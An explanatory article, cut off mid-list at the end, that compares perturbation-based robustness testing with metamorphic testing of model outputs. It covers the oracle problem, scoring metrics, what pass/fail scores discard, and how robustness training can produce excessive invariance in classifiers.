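# Robustness testing under perturbations compared with metamorphic testing of model outputs

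## What is a robustness test, what is a metamorphic test, and how are they related?

Robustness testing and metamorphic testing both check software, including machine-learning models, by running it on related inputs and comparing the results. A robustness test applies a perturbation, which is a change to the input that should not matter, such as adding faint noise to a photograph or swapping a word for a synonym. It then checks that the model still gives the same answer or still completes its task. A metamorphic test checks whether the outputs for related inputs follow a chosen rule. The rule may require equal outputs, or it may require a larger number, a shorter list or an opposite verdict. Testers use these comparisons because they often have no practical way to tell whether a single output is correct.

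### The oracle problem

In software engineering, a test oracle is any means of checking whether an output is correct. *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) describes the oracle problem as having no oracle, or having one that takes too many resources to use.

Suppose a booking site returns several hundred hotels for a search in a large city. Nobody can tell whether the results are complete and correct without compiling an independent list. But if the user then filters for four stars or more, the new list should be a subset of the old one. If a hotel appears only after the filter is applied, the tester knows there is a fault, even without knowing the correct list.

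Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, check Google against the rule that adding a keyword to a search should never increase the number of results. A search for "metamorphic" gave about 4.2 million results and a search for "metamorphic testing" gave 8,380, which is consistent with the rule. Comparing counts is a weaker test than checking for a subset, since a shorter list can still contain a page that the longer list lacks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic Relation Generation*, give a subset rule that the results of a search restricted to one internet domain should all be among the results of the unrestricted search.

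The oracle problem is severe in machine learning. The ground truth for an input (its correct answer) usually comes from a human labeller, and *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, notes that companies commonly buy labels from outside firms at considerable expense. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) stresses that language models add a further complication, because a question or a request for code may have many acceptable answers, so a labeller cannot write down a single right one.

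### The general form of a metamorphic relation

The original input of a test is the source input, and the input that the tester derives from it is the follow-up input. In the hotel example these are the plain search and the filtered search. A metamorphic relation has an "if" part, the input relation, which states how the inputs are connected, and a "then" part, the output relation, which states how the outputs must be connected as a result. For a function f and two or more inputs,

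Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

Here f is the function that the program should compute. The tester checks the relation on the actual program, and a violation occurs when the input relation holds but the output relation does not.

The standard example is the sine function, for which sin(π − x) = sin(x) holds exactly. The input relation is x₂ = π − x₁ and the output relation is f(x₁) = f(x₂). Suppose a program returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people could say whether that is right, but without a table of sines, a tester can still run the program on π − 12, which is about −8.858, and compare the two results, allowing for rounding. Because any x can be the source input, a computer can draw x at random and repeat the check thousands of times without human help.

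Some relations need more than two inputs. Li and colleagues give the example of matrix multiplication, where A×B + A×C must equal A×(B + C). The two products on the left come from two source inputs, and the product on the right comes from a single follow-up input. In other relations, the tester needs the first output to build the follow-up input. In the domain search, for example, the tester has to find a domain that occurs in the first results. *MR-Scout* (Xu, Terragni and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a fuller version of the formula, in which the input relation may also include the source outputs.

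The output relation can also be an inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of a developer's test for a text-layout library, which checks that text is never wider than the same text in bold. They searched 701 open-source projects for tests that compare the results of two or more runs and found over 11,000, so programmers evidently write metamorphic relations quite often, whether or not they know the term.

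### Robustness as the equality case

Zhang and colleagues define the robustness of a model h at an input x as follows. For every x′,

‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ δ ⇒ h(x′) = h(x).

Every input within distance δ of x must receive the same prediction as x. The subscript p specifies how distance is measured. With p = 2 it is ordinary Euclidean distance, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single element, such as one pixel of an image.

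The robustness condition has the form of a metamorphic relation. The source input is x, the follow-up input is x′, the input relation is closeness and the output relation is equality. A metamorphic relation that requires the outputs to be the same is called an invariance relation, so the robustness condition is an invariance relation for nearby inputs. The sine rule is also an invariance relation, but its inputs can be far apart, such as 12 and −8.858. For text and program code, numerical distance is often a poor guide, so testers commonly replace "close to x" with "means the same as x".

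*Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) writes a metamorphic relation as f(g(x)) = h(f(x)), where g is the change to the input and h (here a mapping, no longer a model) is the change that should follow in the output. If h leaves the output as it is, the relation is one of invariance. In sin(−x) = −sin(x), h reverses the sign. A robustness tester may try hundreds of choices of g, but h is restricted to "no change". The notation does not cover every metamorphic relation, since the rule about bold text gives only a lower limit for the second width, not a formula.

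A second common definition of robustness compares correctness instead of answers. Zhang and colleagues write it as r = E(S) − E(δ(S)), the correctness of a system minus its correctness under perturbation. They allow the perturbation to affect the training data or the learning program as well as the input. Unlike the equality condition, this measure needs ground truth, and the two can disagree. For example, a classifier that mistakes a dog for a cat in a clean photograph and for a horse in a noisy copy has changed its answer but lost no accuracy. For robot controllers, correctness is usually measured by success at the task instead of accuracy.

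A robustness test checks outputs only for an unchanged final answer or continued success. We can call a relation output-aware if it requires more of the outputs than this. The boundary is a little blurred when outputs are numbers. For instance, Zhang and colleagues' definition of global robustness lets the outputs for neighbouring inputs differ by up to a small amount ε. If the model's answer is itself a number, this only requires the answer to stay the same within a tolerance. If the number is a confidence score behind a label, the relation is output-aware, because it limits how much the score can change, which the label alone would not show.

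### What a violation proves

*Datamorphic Testing* (2019) defines a metamorphic relation as one that must hold whenever the program is correct on all the inputs involved. So if the relation fails, the program is wrong on at least one of those inputs, though finding out which takes further work. For example, the sines of 12 and π − 12 are equal, so if a sine program returns −0.5365 for the first and 0.2 for the second, either result or both could be wrong.

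Passing a metamorphic test proves much less than failing one. A program that returns 1 for every input would always satisfy sin(π − x) = sin(x), but it would fail sin(−x) = −sin(x). This is a reason to use several relations of different kinds. Liu and colleagues planted faults in five Java programs and asked university students to devise relations for them. A small number of diverse relations found faults about as well as a true oracle did. However, the programs were ordinary algorithms with clear specifications, so it would be rash to expect the same result for a learned model, whose specification is often in doubt.

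All of this assumes that the relation is valid. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) gives an example of an invalid one, which requires the sum of two numbers to increase when both are multiplied by a constant greater than 1. About 1% of the tests violated it, and in those tests both numbers were zero. The sum therefore stayed at zero, so the relation was at fault although the program was correct. *GenMorph* (2023), which describes a tool for generating relations automatically, defines a false positive as a pair of inputs for which both outputs are correct but the relation fails.

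Validity is harder to judge with language, because whether a perturbation should leave the output unchanged depends partly on the kind of output the model gives. Zheng and colleagues take a sentiment classifier with three labels (positive, neutral and negative) and change "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent". The label should stay positive, so equality is a reasonable output relation. If the model instead returned a rating from one to five stars, equality would be a bad rule for the same pair of sentences, because a tester might well expect the rating to rise.

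### Where the method came from

*Metamorphic Testing* (1998), a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, introduced the method. They observed that testers usually disregard tests that the program passes, and proposed deriving new tests from them. Segura and colleagues trace the idea of comparing runs further back, to checks on numerical programs and to a fault-tolerance technique called data diversity. Those methods relied on identities, and the 1998 report generalised them to relations of any type.

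The founding report's first example is a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part still to be searched. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and the number 25, the program correctly returns position 6, but it has a bug that skips one element whenever it moves to the right half of the list. Chen and colleagues then search for the neighbours of 25. The program should find 18 at position 5 and 40 at position 7, but it finds neither, so the follow-up outputs are wrong even though the source output was right. The test expects neighbouring numbers to return neighbouring positions, not equal outputs, so this example was already output-aware by the definition above.

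Segura and colleagues counted 119 papers on metamorphic testing published up to November 2015. Li and colleagues report that it is the only new testing method added to an ISO/IEC/IEEE standard in two decades.

### How researchers use the two terms

Machine learning research has left much of this breadth unused. Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, reviewed 45 studies of models that read or write program code, all of which used metamorphic testing to measure robustness. Researchers usually rewrite a program without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming a variable or replacing a "for" loop with an equivalent "while" loop, and then check that the model's prediction stays the same. The studies' shared focus is partly due to the review's design, since Asgari and colleagues set out to study how researchers evaluate robustness. Still,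 they present this pattern as a limitation of current practice and note that the method could equally test fairness, explanations or hallucination (a model's fabrication of facts).

They also found that authors describe the same activity under different names, including adversarial attacks, counterfactual examples and obfuscation. Authors also apply the metamorphic label to robustness tests. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) studies language models that write formal properties for hardware designs, and describes its approach as metamorphic. Its perturbations are renamed identifiers, redundant brackets and reordered operands, and a principal measure is how often a correct result becomes wrong, so it tests whether the models continue to succeed. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026)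 uses metamorphic relations to test robustness. It sorts changes in the software's confidence and localization into four levels, from minor to large, and counts only moderate and large changes as violations. Its verdicts therefore depend on thresholds set by domain experts and lack the strict logic of the sine example.

Whether a study calls its tests robustness tests or metamorphic tests is therefore a poor guide to what it checked, and the output relation is a better guide. Research on language models is more varied than research on code models. The 93 studies in Zheng and colleagues' survey include work on hallucination, fairness, dialogue and autonomous agents, although the survey's introductory example is the synonym test with equal labels. *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (2022) departs further from the robustness pattern, using three classes of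 relation to test whether a language model is internally consistent.

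## What do perturbation tests leave unexamined in the outputs?

A robustness test usually records only whether each output is right or wrong, or whether it changed, and discards other information about the output. Testers tend to put far more work into the inputs than into scoring the outputs.

### The steps of a conventional test

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) presents a testing tool whose procedure is typical of current practice. The tester starts with a trained model and a set of labelled inputs, then chooses the perturbations and their strength. One of the paper's five benchmarks tests RoBERTa, a language model, on judging whether two questions mean the same thing, using 1,000 pairs of questions from Quora. The perturbations are synonyms, typing errors, contractions and punctuation changes, at strengths from zero to five edits per sentence. The tool makes the edits, runs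 the model on the results and computes the share of pairs that the model still judges correctly. The other four benchmarks use images (handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs and street scenes), with perturbations such as blur and brightness.

Perturbations can interact, so a lane detector that works in fog and works with motion blur might still fail when both are present. TestifAI therefore also covers combinations. Three perturbations at six levels each, counting zero, give 6³ = 216 combinations, and testing them all on 10,000 images takes 2.16 million runs of the model. TestifAI runs only the 91 combinations that involve at most two perturbations and trains a second model to predict the accuracy for the other 125. This, together with a rule for stopping once a score has settled, cuts the number of runs by roughly 60 to 80%. Arif and colleagues report an overall error below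 7%, although the error reached about 11 percentage points where all three perturbations were strong.

All this ingenuity goes into the inputs. For the outputs, the tool records only whether each run succeeded, even for the street scenes, where the model has to find several objects in one picture.

### Three ways to compute the score

Let h be the model, x₁, …, xₘ the inputs, y₁, …, yₘ their labels and τ₁, …, τₙ the perturbations. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The accuracy under perturbation τⱼ is

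Aⱼ = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[h(τⱼ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ].

This is TestifAI's score, if we treat each combination as one perturbation. It needs a label for every input. The consistency rate needs none, because it compares the model's answer with the model's own earlier answer:

Cⱼ = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[h(τⱼ(xᵢ)) = h(xᵢ)].

A company could therefore compute it on customer messages that nobody has labelled. Liao (2024), in *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, also gives a stricter version, which counts an input only if all n perturbed copies receive the original answer. Worst-case accuracy applies the same strictness to correctness:

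W = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ 1[h(τⱼ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ].

The product Πⱼ is 1 only if the model is correct on every perturbed copy of xᵢ, so a single mistake removes the input from the count. W cannot be higher than the lowest Aⱼ, and it can be much lower. If we rotate each photograph by ten different angles and the model misreads each one at exactly one angle, its average accuracy is 90%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero.

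Neither figure shows where the mistakes fall. Liao gives the example of a model that works well for rotations under 10 degrees and badly beyond that. Its average score is poor, but it may still be usable with a camera that stays roughly level. This is a reason to report results for each angle separately, which would restore information about the inputs, though each result would still be a single score.

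### When only crashes count

Software engineers also use "robustness" in an older sense, for a program's ability to cope with invalid input or unexpected situations. They usually test it by fuzzing, in which a tool feeds the program random or partly random input and watches for crashes and hangs. A crash is a convenient sign of failure because testers can recognise it without knowing the correct output. But Zhou, Tse and Witheridge (2019) point out in *Metamorphic Robustness Testing* that a fuzzer has difficulty detecting a program that accepts bad input and returns a wrong result.

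Zhou and colleagues wanted to find errors of this second type in Scopus and the Web of Science, two databases that count how often other papers cite a given paper. They could not use fuzzing because outsiders cannot insert faulty references into the databases, but authors already make many mistakes in their reference lists. In one case, an author dropped an initial from a name and wrote "Fault based" for "Fault-based" in a title. The Web of Science still linked the reference to the right paper, but Scopus did not until the researchers reported the missing link.

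Nobody has an independent list of the citations a paper should have, so undercounting is very hard to detect one paper at a time. The researchers used a metamorphic relation between large groups of papers. If two groups do not differ systematically in anything that affects their impact, their average citation counts should be similar. The researchers grouped 140,000 highly cited papers from Scopus by the number of hyphens in the title and found that the average count fell as the number of hyphens rose. A second set of 34,982 papers from the Web of Science showed the same pattern. Two further relations also failed, that older papers should have more citations than newer ones and that comparable groups should gain citations at similar rates as they age. The hyphen pattern largely persisted among titles of similar length and appeared within separate fields such as chemistry.

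Zhou and colleagues concluded that authors leave hyphens out of a paper's title when they cite it, and that databases then fail to match the reference. Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science, replied that it does not rely on titles to link references to papers, so a missing hyphen alone cannot prevent a link. Chen and Tse (2021), in *New Visions on Metamorphic Testing after a Quarter of a Century*, acknowledge this "strong rebuttal" but still present the finding as a success for metamorphic testing.

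The finding is weaker evidence of a fault than a violated sine rule would be, because the relation holds only if hyphenated papers are otherwise like the rest. Controlling for length, year and field cannot rule out every other difference. If Clarivate is right about its own system, something else must cause the pattern in the Web of Science, and the same cause could affect Scopus. The corrected Scopus record proves that links can go missing, but we can learn little from it about how often hyphens are the cause. The method did at least test the numbers the databases returned, which a search for crashes would have ignored.

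### What a single mark discards

Modern robustness tests of machine-learning models often look at very little of the answer. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, provide a good illustration because they recorded more than the final decision. They tested four commercial services in which a language model reads an uploaded document. They used 1,000 cases covering medical questions, social decisions and credit risk, and presented each with the same content in four formats: plain text, Markdown (text with light formatting marks), JSON (named fields) and CSV (a table with values separated by commas). With three repetitions, this made 48,000 runs.

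In 41.33% of comparisons, the decision differed between at least two formats. One of the credit cases concerned a 50-year-old married man with a single late payment in six months. Given the Markdown file, Google's service predicted with 80% confidence that he would default. Given the JSON file, it predicted with 95% confidence that he would not. A consistency rate counts this as one changed answer, leaving out the direction of the change and the service's greater confidence in the second answer. The direction matters because wrongly predicting a default may deny a customer a loan, while wrongly ruling one out may cost the bank money.

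The service also had to list the evidence for each decision. It cited the late payment and the outstanding balance for the Markdown file, but the man's age, sex and marital status for the JSON file. Across the whole study, the cited evidence changed substantially between formats in 25.14% of comparisons, and the decision stayed the same in 36.44% of these. So in about 9% of all comparisons, a test that checked only the decision would have passed even though the cited evidence had changed substantially.

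These figures call for some caution. The services' lists of evidence do not record how the model reached its decision. The researchers sorted the items into broad categories by keyword and set a threshold for how much overlap was enough, which two experts checked on 20 samples. Some of the changed decisions are also due to chance. With one dataset, OpenAI's service gave the same decision in all three runs for only 14% of the CSV files, against more than 95% of the files in each other format, so two runs on the same CSV file would often disagree as well. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are no longer current, so the exact rates may not hold for newer services.

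Other kinds of information disappear in the same way, as some hypothetical cases show:

- The size of a change. A review model gives five stars to a review, and after a typing error it gives either four stars or one. A same-or-different test records a change in both cases.
- Confidence behind an unchanged label. A classifier's confidence that an X-ray is normal falls from 99% to 51% when the image gets slightly darker. The label is still "normal", so the test passes.
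- Ranking. A search engine keeps the same first result after a spelling mistake, but the second result drops to the fifth page. A test that checks only the first result passes.
- Position. A tester shifts a street photograph 40 pixels to the right. The detector still reports a pedestrian, but leaves the box around the pedestrian where it was. If the score checks only the names of the objects, the test passes.
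- The path to a result. A robot arm delivers a cup both before and after a change in lighting, but the second time it swings within a few centimetres of someone's face. Both runs count as successes.

The case of the misplaced box has a standard remedy. Liao describes a property called equivariance, which requires the output to change in the same way as the input:

h(τ(x)) = τ(h(x)).

If an image shifts by 40 pixels, its bounding box should shift by the same amount, so an unchanged box is an error. This property, called equivariance, has no obvious meaning for a plain class label such as "pedestrian", because a label has no position or orientation.

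### Losses hidden by gains

Averaging the marks removes still more information. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, for example, models write formal statements that each give the conditions for one assignment in the hardware code. The 40 test programs contain 295 assignments. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a small open model, wrote correct statements for 159 of them (53.9%) when the code used its original identifiers and for 188 (63.7%) when it used neutral names such as "id_000".

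Judged by accuracy alone, the renaming did no harm and perhaps helped. But 31 of the 159 statements that had been correct were now wrong, while 60 others had gone from wrong to right. Let N be the number of assignments, B the number correct at the start, L the number lost and G the number gained. Then

change in accuracy = (G − L)/N = 29/295 = 9.8 percentage points,

share of correct answers lost = L/B = 31/159 = 19.5%,

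share of all answers that changed between right and wrong = (L + G)/N = 91/295 = 30.8%.

The first formula subtracts losses from gains, so its result can be close to zero even when both are large. The 60 gains elsewhere do little to help an engineer who relied on those 31 statements. Across two models and three types of rewriting, the share of correct answers lost ranged from 9.7% to 27.0%. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the 19.5% figure runs from about 9% to 31%. Still, a manual check of 30 of the losses found no errors in the automatic scoring.

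The document study contains a similar case. On medical exam questions, Anthropic's service scored 55.43% with Markdown files and 57.16% with JSON files, but its answers differed between the two formats on 16.14% of the questions. Because the questions were multiple choice, some of these differences may be between two wrong answers.

The remedy requires no extra model runs. The tester already has outputs for both versions of every input, and only needs to keep them in pairs instead of averaging the results for each version separately. The consistency rate compares these pairs without labels, but it cannot distinguish a correct answer that became wrong from a wrong answer that became correct.

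### Two models that pass

The scores can mislead even when the tester keeps the pairs. Suppose a test set has 100 film reviews, 50 positive and 50 negative, and the perturbation replaces "film" with "movie".

The first model answers "positive" whatever its input, like the program that returns 1 for every sine. Its answer never changes, so its consistency rate is 100%, but its accuracy is 50% before and after the perturbation. A real product is unlikely to be this crude, although training for stability can make a model somewhat less responsive to its input.

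The second model answers "positive" if the review contains the word "good" and "negative" otherwise. Suppose 46 of the positive reviews contain "good" and the other four use different words of praise. Of the negative reviews, 47 do not contain "good" and three contain "not good". The model is then right on 46 + 47 = 93 reviews. Replacing "film" with "movie" never changes its answers, so its consistency rate is 100% and its accuracy under perturbation is 93%. With only one perturbation, its worst-case accuracy is also 93%, so the model looks good on every score.

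If we assume that "good" determines the sentiment of the 46 positive reviews that contain it, changing it to "not good" should make the correct answer "negative" in every case. The model still classifies all 46 as "positive". A conventional robustness test would never include this edit, because it changes the correct answer. Real language models are also known to handle negation poorly.

### What labels can and cannot fix

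Comparing the constant model's answers with the labels shows that half are wrong. More generally, this comparison identifies models that are consistently wrong on the test inputs, which the consistency rate cannot do.

The labels are much less help with the keyword model. They mark the three "not good" reviews as errors, but these are among seven mistakes, and a tester can't tell from a score of 93% that the three have a common cause. If those reviewers had written "bad" instead, the score would be 96% and the fault would not appear at all. The tester could write and label some negated reviews, but someone would first have to think of a change that ought to alter the answer, and a perturbation test leaves out that step. Sometimes a model's purpose is to respond to such changes. Liao mentions models that assess the size of vegetables, which would be useless if size didn't affect their output.

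Labels also cover only the part of the output that the labeller wrote down. A tester can pay for more detailed labels, such as boxes around every pedestrian or a full ranking of search results, which fills some of the gaps above. Confidence is harder to label, because nobody can look at a single review and decide whether 83% is the right level of confidence that it is positive. A tester can much more easily judge that the figure should not fall when the reviewer adds a sentence of praise, and can check this with two outputs and no label.

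## Can a model be too stable, and does robustness training make it so?

The keyword model described above still classifies a review as positive after the tester changes "good" to "not good". This is an invariance error, meaning that the model keeps its answer when the correct answer has changed. Robustness tests look for the opposite mistake, a sensitivity error, in which the model changes its answer even though the correct answer is the same. Robustness training teaches a model to keep its answer, so it might reduce sensitivity errors but increase invariance errors. Experiments on handwritten digits and small graphs found that this can happen. The evidence for photographs is weaker, and the results may not carry over to language models.

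### Why a robustness score rewards invariance errors

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define both errors for perturbations of limited size. Let f be the classifier and O(x) the ground truth for x, with O(x) = ⊥ if x shows nothing that a person could label. Start from an input x that the model classifies correctly, so that f(x) = O(x) = y. A sensitivity adversarial example is an input x* with

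f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

An invariance adversarial example is an input x* with

f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), O(x*) ≠ ⊥ and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

"Adversarial" means that someone has deliberately searched for the input. The first definition does not mention O(x*), because it assumes that a change of size ε or less never alters the correct answer. The usual measure of robustness makes the same assumption:

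robust error = E[ max 1[f(x + Δ) ≠ y] ], with the maximum over all ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here E is the average over all test inputs, so the robust error is 1 minus the worst-case accuracy over every perturbation within distance ε. The label y is the label of the original input x. Suppose that changing 20 pixels, a perturbation within ε, turns a 3 into a 5. If the model still answers "3", its answer matches y and counts as correct, but if it answers "5", as a person would, that counts as an error. A model can therefore reach a robust error of zero only by misreading the second image.

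### Ordinary networks already ignore a great deal

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced invariance-based adversarial examples in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an image classifier that can run backwards, from its output to the image that produced it. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the output contains one number for each class, plus many numbers that play no part in the classification. They combined the 1,000 class numbers from one photograph with the unused numbers from another and ran the classifier backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first.

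The network's error rate of 29.5% was between those of two standard networks, VGG19 and ResNet18. The researchers also found such images for ResNet-152, a standard network that cannot be run backwards, by searching for them step by step.

Jacobsen and colleagues blamed the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using every relevant feature. To test this, they added a single pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, placed so that its position identified the digit. A standard network made no errors on these images. When the researchers removed the pixel, it got 73.8% wrong, because it had learned to rely on the pixel and ignore the digit's shape. A modified objective, which discourages the network from leaving information about the label in the unused numbers, reduced the reversible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7%, which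 is still high for reading digits.

None of these networks had robustness training, so it cannot be the only cause of excessive stability. The researchers also did not limit how much an image could change, so it remained unclear whether invariance errors occur within the small neighbourhoods that robustness tests use.

### Robustness training on handwritten digits

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) examines those neighbourhoods. One of its examples is a digit classifier that first converts every pixel to pure black or white. Most pixels in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, are already close to black or white, so the classifier is very robust to small changes in brightness. But a grey stroke just below the conversion threshold may make a person see a 4 where there was a 1, while the converted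 image stays the same.

Another example uses two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier predicts which sphere a point lies on from its distance to the centre, but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, which makes almost no difference on ordinary test points. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by increasing only the ignored coordinates. The classifier's output cannot change, so this is an invariance error. The attacker can also take a point on the outer sphere, shrink the 490 coordinates that the classifier uses and enlarge the other ten to keep the point on the sphere. The classifier now classifies it as inner, which is a sensitivity error. Both errors arise because the classifier ignores ten coordinates, but a robustness test that started only from the inner sphere would find neither.

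The 2019 paper also introduced an attack on real digit classifiers, which Tramèr and colleagues extended. The main version works as follows:

1. Take a test image, such as an 8.
2. Slightly rotate, shift, slant and resize the training images of other digits, and pick the one closest to the 8. Suppose it is a 3.
3. Find the groups of pixels where the two images differ, and copy various combinations of these groups onto the 8.
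4. Use a generative model to choose the combination that looks most like a real 3.

The successful images differed from the originals in a median of 25 of 784 pixels. A second version blends the test image towards another digit but changes no pixel by more than ε, set to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. None of these methods uses the classifier under test, so the same images can test any model.

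Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. The few-pixel attack succeeded on 55 of 100 images, and the blending attack on 21 at ε = 0.3 and 37 at ε = 0.4. Editing by hand had an 88% success rate at ε = 0.4.

The table compares six models. "Accuracy under attack" is the conventional score, which uses the original labels. "Agreement" is the share of successfully altered images on which the model gives the new digit that people saw.

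| Model | Accuracy under attack, blending limit (ε = 0.3) | Agreement, blending (ε = 0.3) | Accuracy under attack, 25 pixels | Agreement, few pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended (ResNet-18) | 0% | 33% | 0% | 80% |
| ℓ∞ PGD | 92% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 63% | 47% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 43% | 58% |
| ℓ₀ Sparse | 8% | 19% | 45% | 38% |
| ℓ₂ PGD | 1% | 5% | 40% | 27% |

The two PGD models come from adversarial training. At each step, an attack searches within a set limit (per pixel for ℓ∞, Euclidean for ℓ₂) for the perturbation that most increases the model's error. The model then trains on the perturbed image with the original label. The other three defences rely mainly on the design of the classifier.

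The two models that best resisted changes within the blending limit agreed with people on none of the images whose digit had changed. All five defended models also did worse than the undefended one on both attacks. However, the blending percentages seem to come from only 21 images, so the undefended model's 33% is about seven images. The result also depends on which undefended model is used. The one in the 2019 paper agreed with people on only 54% of the few-pixel images, a lower score than two of the defended models, whose scores are the same in both papers.

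In a further experiment, Tramèr and colleagues avoided some of this problem by varying only the strength of the training. They trained a series of models with ε from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as ε rose. Even the models trained with ε below 0.1 matched people's labels less often than an undefended model did. They also tested a model with certified robustness, meaning a mathematical proof that its accuracy stays above a stated level, here 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 blended images, this model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. These results are consistent with the proof, which covers accuracy on the original labels.

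### Why no single radius is right

The theoretical argument is easiest to see with two classes. Suppose a classifier uses the temperature in degrees Celsius and the light level on an arbitrary scale to predict whether ice can form on a road. The correct answer is "ice" whenever the temperature is below zero, whatever the light level.

The point (−2, 0) represents −2 degrees and a light level of 0. With ε = 3, the ball around this point crosses the true boundary and includes (1, 0), where the correct answer is "no ice". A model that is robust throughout the ball must answer "ice" at (1, 0), which is an invariance error. With ε = 1, the ball does not cross the boundary, but it leaves out (−2, 5), where only the light has changed. A model can therefore be robust throughout this smaller ball and still make a sensitivity error at (−2, 5). Any ball around (−2, 0) large enough to include (−2, 5)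 also includes temperatures above zero.

In general, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different valid label. In the example it is 2. If ε is larger than ε*(x), a model that is robust at x must make an invariance error. If ε is smaller, the model may still make sensitivity errors further away. The argument assumes that some inputs with the same label as x are further from it than some inputs with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a goldfinch. Pasting a pineapple over the bird changes the image by the same Euclidean distance as adding random noise that leaves the bird easy to recognise.

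A classifier that always gave the correct answer would make neither error, so the "tradeoff" in the paper's title does not mean that every model must make one or the other. The argument shows only that a low robust error at one radius cannot rule out both.

A model with too large a radius can still be accurate on ordinary test images if the dataset contains few images near the true boundary. MNIST digits are unusually tidy, all centred and upright, so a model can use other features in place of shape. Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and that this feature survives perturbations of ε = 0.4. Robustness training favours features that are hard to change, even if they do not define the digit.

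### Is the neighbourhood to blame?

One can accept all of this and still defend robustness as a goal. In the road example, a tester could measure light in units ten times larger. The point (−2, 5) would become (−2, 0.5), and a ball of radius 1 would include it without crossing zero degrees. On this view, the tester chose a poor neighbourhood but was still reasonable to want a stable answer under changes that don't matter.

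This reply is largely right about the large radii in the MNIST experiments, and several remedies follow from it. One is to use smaller radii and vary them between inputs. In 2019 Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so a single radius for a whole dataset is hard to justify. Another is to ask people to relabel a sample of the perturbed images before treating the original labels as correct.

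A tester can also use changes known to preserve the label, such as small rotations and shifts. When Tramèr and colleagues added these to adversarial training on MNIST, the resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained with a large ε still did worse than an undefended model. We also can't expect to find a perfect measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues prove that such a measure would already solve the classification task, because we could keep one example of each class and give every new image the label of its nearest example.

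Later work suggests that the usual radius for photographs is also too large for some images, though for far fewer than on MNIST. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the standard limit of 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. Their best model reached 74% accuracy under attack. In a small study, they estimated that people would reach only about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. If so, a model could score much above 90% only by keeping labels that people would reject. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that attacks should produce only images that still fit the original label. The share of images that no longer fit may be lower for other models, since attacks on robust networks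 tend to mislead people more than attacks on ordinary ones.

The evidence in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) is less formal. The paper describes attacks within the same limit that made a house look like a road and the sea look like a mountain, both to the model and to a lecture audience. The audience chose from only a few classes, which may have made the new label easier to accept.

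*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes a more extreme form of stability. Borji altered photographs until they turned into coloured noise, choosing changes that kept the classifier's answer the same. On CIFAR-10 the classifier still gave the original label every time, with almost complete confidence, while a second network standing in for a human viewer fell to 48.5% accuracy. A pilot with five people also found a gap between people and the classifier. The most distorted images contain nothing a person could label, so they fall outside Tramèr and colleagues' definition of an invariance adversarial example. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success. But the attack already worked almost every time on ordinary networks, so the experiment could hardly have shown whether training makes the problem worse.

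### Losing sensitivity without wrong labels

Adversarial training with a large ε can make a model too stable because it gives the model some wrong labels to learn from, but a model can also become too stable when every training label is correct. Dong and Qin (2026) showed this in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, using a task where we can prove mathematically whether the correct answer has changed.

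The task is to find a minimum spanning tree. Imagine a group of towns and a list of possible cables between them, each with a price. The minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects every town, and the model has to label each possible cable as in or out. The researchers used three kinds of edit:

- They attach a second group of towns by a single cable. This creates no new loop through the original towns, so every original label provably stays the same.
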